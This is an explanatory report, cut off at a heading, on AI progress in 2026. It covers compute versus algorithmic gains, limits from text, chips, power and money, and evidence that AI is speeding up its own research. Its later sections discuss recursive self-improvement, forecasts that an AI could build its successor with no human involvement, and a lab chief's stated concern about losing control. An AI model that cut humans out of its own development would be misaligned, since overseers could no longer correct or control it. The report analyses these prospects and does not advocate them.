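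On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases much less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the previous few years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

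GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train if OpenAI used ten times as much compute as for GPT-4, as Karpathy estimated. Every Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was far more capable, and some used less than half as much compute. More compute in the final training run cannot explain that difference, so most of it must come from better pretraining methods, better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at answer time.

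The disclosure does not rule out large runs, however. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" of the models could exclude the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods then reduced the compute needed about threefold. The disclosed figure also covers only the training of each released model. If a smaller Claude learned from a larger one's outputs, its total does not include the compute used to train the larger one.

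Anthropic's loss figures also suggest that efficiency is improving. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 in June 2026, and Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September. If all the Fable models are about the same size, a smaller model achieved a lower loss than a larger one within three months. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from better algorithms, because Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 on more text.

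McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he concedes that it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The claim is flattering, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he made it while arguing that lawmakers should regulate models above 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, a change he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

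Some support comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR studied about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the speedup. METR suspects that the main cause is AI's help with the research. This finding concerns only the speedup, however, and growth in compute could still explain a good part of the progress Anthropic was already making.

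Other companies give compute more of the credit. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and Google DeepMind credited compute and organisational investment for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Each company could be right about its own models. OpenAI may have been catching up on large pretraining runs after two difficult years, while Anthropic found ways to do without them.

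### Would algorithms keep improving without more compute?

Even Kaplan thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, produce synthetic data and run reinforcement learning, so a company can keep its final training runs small while its total use of compute grows quickly. The disclosure about 10²⁶ FLOP therefore does not show that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if the supply of chips stopped growing.

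The idea that better hardware leads to better algorithms is older than language models. Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Algorithms Gain Like Chips?* observed that algorithms in many areas of computing had improved about as fast as the chips they ran on. Its preferred explanation was that there are always plenty of decent ideas, but most are hard to explore on limited hardware. It later suggested that people may also already know better algorithms that only work on larger machines. Gundlach and colleagues' results for the transformer fit this second explanation. Chinchilla fits both, because DeepMind had to train over 400 models to find the right balance of model size and data, and the correction saves much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

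If many ideas help much only at large scale, a laboratory can't rely on small experiments to find them. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method improves efficiency by only 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller scale might well discard it.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows that small experiments can also produce a lot of progress, at least on a small model. It took a lot of labour. METR estimates that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, and two of the most active contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. More researchers, human or artificial, could therefore speed up this kind of work without more chips. Major ideas may also be left to find. Pachocki thinks simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances in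 pretraining could come as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

So algorithmic progress would probably slow without more compute, but not stop. Nobody has measured how much it would slow, and the answer affects how we should interpret the earlier division of credit. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and compute fourfold, efficiency accounts for 56 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale. But if half of that contribution depends on compute continuing to grow, only 28 per cent of the growth comes from efficiency gains that don't need more compute.

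## Will data, chips, power or money run out?

None of the four had stopped AI progress by December 2026. Only the stock of human-written text is nearly fixed, and developers have several ways to make it last longer. Chips and power are scarce, but their supply has so far kept up with the best-known forecast or beaten it. Money is the most likely to slow the growth of computing power, perhaps around the end of the decade, because spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy for long.

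### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of text people have published with the amount developers train on. In a 2024 revision, they used the size of Google's index to estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without hurting the model, but they can train on the good part several times. After adjusting for both, the researchers estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

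The largest known training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the time until one training run uses the whole stock is

years = ln(400/10) / ln(2.4) = 4.2

This gives the paper's median date of 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032. A training run of that size would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, because small models are cheaper to run. This could bring the date forward by about a year.

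New writing doesn't help much, because the web grows by at most about 10 per cent a year. Paying people to write more would be impractical, since ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks might add enough to delay the date when data runs out by a year and a half, if the companies that own them were willing to violate their users' privacy.

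The first version of the paper had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The predicted date is now later, partly because researchers learned to filter web pages well enough to match books and other curated sources. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, so a shortage of text had evidently not stopped pretraining by then.

Training runs have also used less compute than the projection assumed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, less than 5 per cent of the effective stock. Developers may well use more text than that ratio implies. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the top of that range is close to the effective stock. The leading laboratories don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't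 tell how close they are to using all of it.

### Repeated and synthetic text

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly text loses its value when a model sees it again. Their formula can be written as

effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

U is the amount of unique text and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, almost as much as four times the amount of fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times the unique text and 40 passes 15.2 times, with a limit of 16.4 times for any number of passes. Villalobos and colleagues had already assumed that repetition could multiply the stock of text by up to five, so further repetition could at most roughly triple their estimate. It would also waste a lot of compute, since 40 passes use 40 times as much as one.

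Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. With ordinary settings, a large model that sees the same text many times begins to memorise it, and its predictions of new text get worse. They prevented this with weight decay, a constant pull on the model's numbers towards zero, which worked best at 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 200 million tokens of text, the two methods together could match what standard training would achieve with about five times as much.

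That saving would offset almost two years of growth in training sets. But 200 million tokens is about a two-millionth of the effective stock, so some of the saving may be lost at full scale.

Images and video are another source of training data. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that they amount to the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much a model can learn from them about language or reasoning.

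Synthetic data can add to the supply too. It can produce a better model than the one that wrote it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Epoch AI also estimated the cost. Suppose a new model has N parameters and needs D tokens, so training takes about 6ND operations. An older model with a tenth of the training compute has about N/3.2 parameters, and it uses two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If it reasons step by step, writing ten tokens for every one that the developer keeps, its text might be as good as the new model needs:

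2 × (N/3.2) × 10D ≈ 6.3ND

Generating the data would then cost about as much as training on it. That would double the total cost but would hardly stop scaling. The estimate is speculative because it assumes that longer reasoning improves training text as much as it improves answers.

The main objection to synthetic text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a fact. If a model writes 1,000 documents and mentions the fact at the same rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it. A successor trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and over many generations most rare facts disappear this way.

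The usual reply is that developers can keep the original human text in the mix, so the rare fact stays in the training data for every generation of models. Tests and proof checkers also add information the model didn't have, by showing which of its answers were right. Several studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues support mixing human and synthetic text, and synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games.

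So collapse is avoidable, but avoiding it doesn't make synthetic text as useful as human text. A model can train on algebra problems it generates, but it can't write an accurate account of an event it has never read about, and most prose has no test that would catch such errors.

### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI asked whether that could continue until 2030 and estimated the largest run that each input would allow:

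| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because a model must process batches of training data one after another, and signals between chips take time. It is too far off to matter this decade.

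Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Power would run short first, then chips.

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster that drew 27 megawatts. The run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the power again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023.

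Such a run would also use almost 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. If one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be around 100 million.

### Chips and power since then

The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and each chip to become 44 per cent faster, so new computing power would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. It now estimates that growth since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold a year. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, but that depended partly on existing factories. Second Thoughts points out that manufacturers can switch this capacity from other chips to AI only once.

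By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At recent growth rates, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, well before the 2030 deadline.

The supply of power for AI has grown faster than expected. The 2024 forecast was that AI would have about 30 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2030, and that the best-supplied company might use 8 GW of it for a single training run. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a later projection of 50 GW. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company expects them to draw a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027, but it will need much of that to serve customers.

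The largest single sites have grown just as quickly. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened, and by May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and no site to beat that until October 2027. Even if companies open the sites they have planned for early 2028 on time, growth will slow, with the record doubling about every ten months from July 2026.

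These sites are far larger than recent training runs require. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A site with 1.1 million H100s, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, 40 times that threshold. A shortage of hardware for one big run is therefore a poor explanation for the modest size of today's runs. Developers are choosing to use their chips for customers, experiments and many smaller runs, though they might choose differently if they had more chips.

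There are still real shortages, mostly of power at a particular place and time. Data centres of every kind use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, by the estimate in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). But a US transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and new power stations have recently waited five years for a grid connection. Many developers are planning their own gas-fired generation instead. Satellite tracking in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* shows that many of these projects are still at an early stage. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency.)

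Local opposition to data centres is growing too. US politicians and residents had proposed at least 86 local moratoriums on them by May 2026, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. That count comes from Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power and so benefits from worries about the grid.

Shortages of other parts can delay the opening of a finished data center. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He attributes most delays to shortages of power, parts and construction workers rather than to nervous investors.

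Developers can afford to work around many of these problems. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power for a chip will cost about 40 per cent as much as the chip, so a company that can buy the chips can usually buy a power station as well. Three to five years of planning would be enough for a large expansion in power supply.

That works for 50 GW but probably not for 500 GW. Horton calculates that if US AI capacity keeps growing at the projected pace after 2030, it will need 500 GW by 2035, more electricity than all American users buy today. On that path, power would become a national limit in the first half of the 2030s.

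### Who pays?

Companies will spend at an annual rate of nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings.

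So far lenders have been willing to finance AI companies' computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue soared. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5 per cent interest rather than the 5.75 per cent charged on most of the protected debt.

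Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, concluded that capital was becoming the main bottleneck. A widely cited projection puts capacity at 156 GW by 2030, which would cost around $7 trillion at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI and The Information could both be right, because a leading laboratory backed by Google and Broadcom can borrow on terms that smaller companies can't get. If demand for AI fell, however, Google and Broadcom would lose sales while having to cover the customer debts they had guaranteed.

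Revenue is rising fast enough to explain the lenders' confidence. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and that spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

No revenue growth can keep this up forever, because spending that grows by 70 per cent a year soon becomes too large for the economy. If spending starts at 1 per cent of world output, the time until it reaches a given limit is

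years = ln(limit / 1%) / ln(1.7)

| Limit, as a share of world output | Years left | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1 | 2028 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 2029 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 2030 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 2032 |

The last row is roughly what the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. The table leaves out economic growth, which at ordinary rates would add only a few months. The exact limit matters little, because raising it from 5 to 10 per cent of output adds just 16 months.

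The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to slow down, dominate the industry or both within the next few years.

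Investment could keep growing if AI made the economy grow much faster. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do a large part of their work would justify trillions in investment. Nobody can rule this out, but a forecast that compute will keep growing without interruption past about 2030 depends on it.

### Scarce inputs or failing returns?

If AI progress were slowing because bigger models and more thinking time were no longer worth their cost, companies would cancel orders and the rent on chips would fall. Instead, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough servers. These are signs of scarce inputs, but they don't prove that a much larger training run would pay for itself, since customers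 are bidding for models that already exist.

A limit on spending would not stop compute growth either, because companies would keep adding chips to the ones they have. If the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually until the end of 2027, and spending then stays flat while each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year, the world's total would grow by about 80 per cent in 2028, 57 per cent in 2029 and 47 per cent in 2030.

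If growth in training compute slowed, AI progress would slow by less. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. If training compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold and efficiency gains continued unchanged, effective compute would still grow ninefold. If half of the efficiency gains slowed along with compute, it would grow about fivefold. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would be about 30 per cent slower in the first case and about half as fast in the second.

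## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, though nobody knows by how much. In November 2026 METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mainly because AI was helping with the research. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in October. If AI can do much of the research, algorithms could keep improving quickly even after spending on chips slows, unless the research runs short of something, such as chips for experiments.

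### How AI helps to build AI

To improve a model, researchers come up with an idea, write code to test it, try it on a small model, study the result and decide whether to use it in the next large training run. AI agents now do part of the work in most of these steps, so researchers can try more ideas in the same time. The resulting model is then better at helping to build its successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some use the term only when no humans are involved, while others use it for any help from AI, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

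By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research division. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown a lot. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

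A large speed-up of one part of the work speeds up the whole much less. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If coding is half the work and becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). If coding took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, improved one piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, which cut training time by about 1 per cent, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. That piece must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so reducing its running time to zero would have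 saved only about 5 per cent.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they can choose projects that need more code when code becomes easier to produce. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In one common kind of model, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^a, where a is the importance of code in the work, so output doubles if a is a third and rises 2.8-fold if a is a half. The assumption about the code is the weak point, since AI can easily write ten lines where a person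 would have written five. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, counts of code, and internal surveys, but refused a few requests. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

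METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain.

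Anthropic was using more training compute every year, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted. AI fits the timing better, because the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of that on a log scale, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

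AI mostly helps with its own development by assisting people. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". One of the researchers told METR that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

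Anthropic's staff believe the effect on their own work is far larger than 1.7. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR called this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly.

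People report smaller gains when the questions are more careful. In a survey by METR (2026), people said that AI tools made them three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. This implies that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, a gain of about 1.7 times. In April, Anthropic put the gain from Mythos at fourfold. Redwood Research argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which it thought very unlikely.

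### How far to trust the estimate

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public to rely on METR's judgement. Full publication might not settle the matter either, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project accept the estimate of an about twofold speed-up, but disagreement remains. METR had reason to find a marked speed-up surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, and this counts in the estimate's favour.

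Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump in ability. If the trend line allows for such a jump, the speed-up is smaller, though progress since October 2025 is still about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had removed, not on the test scores. METR's finding on compute also seems to count against Ord's explanation, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic hasn't published the compute behind each model.

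Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR acknowledges that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or that its earlier models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check this with public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but was convinced by it. Naam reports that two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and a company that spends more on AI agents is both increasing its inputs and getting more help from AI.

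Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have doubled. But the index can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have not been rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What Anthropic measures itself

Anthropic's September post reports that Claude did 26 per cent of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these figures, so the figures may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

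Under Amdahl's law, such a handover would make research only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest as before. METR credits AI with a larger contribution than that, so much of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Tom's Hardware reports two measures that Anthropic published in June. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test that asks each new model to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This speedup was measured on the test code, so it does not show that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster.

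Anthropic has promised much stronger security by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from the company's private numbers and said the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since said in its filing for a share sale that it has crossed the twofold threshold, based on both its current pace and the models it expects next. The company had a motive to report a low number, because crossing the threshold brings costly obligations, but also a motive to report a high one to investors.

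### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole and rated the risk of one as low so far. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed a person's contribution. The share of changes that staff handed over completely rose only from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and finding out why a training run had gone wrong. The company also consulted 12 senior staff, a small group for a conclusion about the whole laboratory.

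Google's index of 92 internal tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 1.3-fold speed-up was not statistically significant, but with only about six months of data, a real speed-up of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so the results do not rule one out. METR said a speed-up as low as 1.3 times would not surprise it at Anthropic. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute.

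Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, gave AI more credit in an interview that the Financial Times published at the end of November. He attributed the faster development of Google's models and their performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). He also said that Google would keep people in charge because of concerns about losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google released several more models in the autumn, so the situation may have changed since the October report. Or he may have been using the term loosely, as Google's co-founder Sergey Brin did when he said, in the same week as that report, that Gemini was helping to create the next Gemini. That can be true even if Gemini's help has no measurable effect on Google's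 pace.

OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said an idea of their own had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

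The three companies' indices can be put side by side, though each uses different tests and periods:

| Company | Recent rate | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | since October 2025 | its own earlier rate | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.118 points a month since April 2026 | 0.091 points a month before | 1.3, not significant |
| OpenAI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024 | 1.2 |

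The last row, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, is the weakest evidence because it compares OpenAI's version of the Epoch index with Epoch AI's own. All three ratios are above 1. They could differ because of how heavily each company relies on AI, how slowly it was improving before, or chance.

### What could limit the effect?

Compute is one likely limit on how much AI can speed up its own development. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in a day, but both the agent and the experiments need chips to run. OpenAI argues in its September report that as AI takes over other tasks, researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks it does worst, and that compute may also become a tighter limit. In August, new security rules cut the computing power that researchers could use for reinforcement learning experiments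 on Astra by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power within that same week, which shows how much demand there was for chips.

How much experiments limit the speed-up depends on whether better thinking can replace them. Suppose that research relies equally on labour and experiments, and that AI multiplies the labour by ten while the number of experiments stays the same. If neither can replace the other, Amdahl's law applies and research goes 1.8 times as fast, or at most twice as fast with unlimited labour. If researchers can partly make up for the lack of experiments by choosing and designing them better, a standard formula in economics gives a speed-up of √10, or about 3.2 times, and more labour would keep raising it without limit.

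Pachocki's comparison with mathematics is the best published case for the second view. If simple ideas in deep learning often go unnoticed, as he believes, AI could start finding them as suddenly as it began to solve open mathematical problems. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly concedes, because deep learning relies more on experiments. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in minutes, but researchers may need a large training run to tell whether a pretraining idea works.

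METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was better placed to look for such limits than any other outsider. But its view of them changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis, so this finding is weaker support than the finding that progress has sped up.

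Human judgement might be the limit instead. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth testing, and that people have to review the agents' often poor work closely before scaling it up. If an agent proposes ten ideas and only a person can pick out the one good one, the agent saves little work. Testing all ten would avoid the need to choose, but it takes ten times the compute, so poor taste makes the chip shortage worse. Naam estimates that agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 9 to 16 minutes, so someone also has to check their work on longer tasks.

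But AI's judgement may improve along with its other abilities. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes that strong coding agents will become research agents that understand experiments better. Codex's suggestions for GPT-6.2 Astra are early evidence that this can happen, though the evidence comes only from a few researchers' accounts. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

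Even without a fixed limit, the loop need not keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR. It depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much more research the next one takes. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research. If each also takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the gaps between generations shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to 6.75. If each takes three times as much, the gaps grow from 12 months to 18 and then to 27. Rodriguez describes a possible future in which two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. One year of data from one company can't show which of these patterns will hold.

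Some forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for research led by Claude and found that it could approach full automation by the end of 2027. But the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the trend may well flatten before then. Most of the speed-up would also come at the very end, because the work not yet automated limits the overall pace (Amdahl's law). If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research could go at most 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent the maximum would be 100 times, provided that there were enough chips for the experiments.

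## Can current methods go all the way, or are new ideas needed?

Nobody has shown that current methods can reach human-level intelligence, or that they can't. But the case against them has become narrower. In 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't reason beyond their training data. The critics' stronger argument is now that models need far more practice than people do to learn, and that they stop learning when training ends.

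### What the critics think is missing

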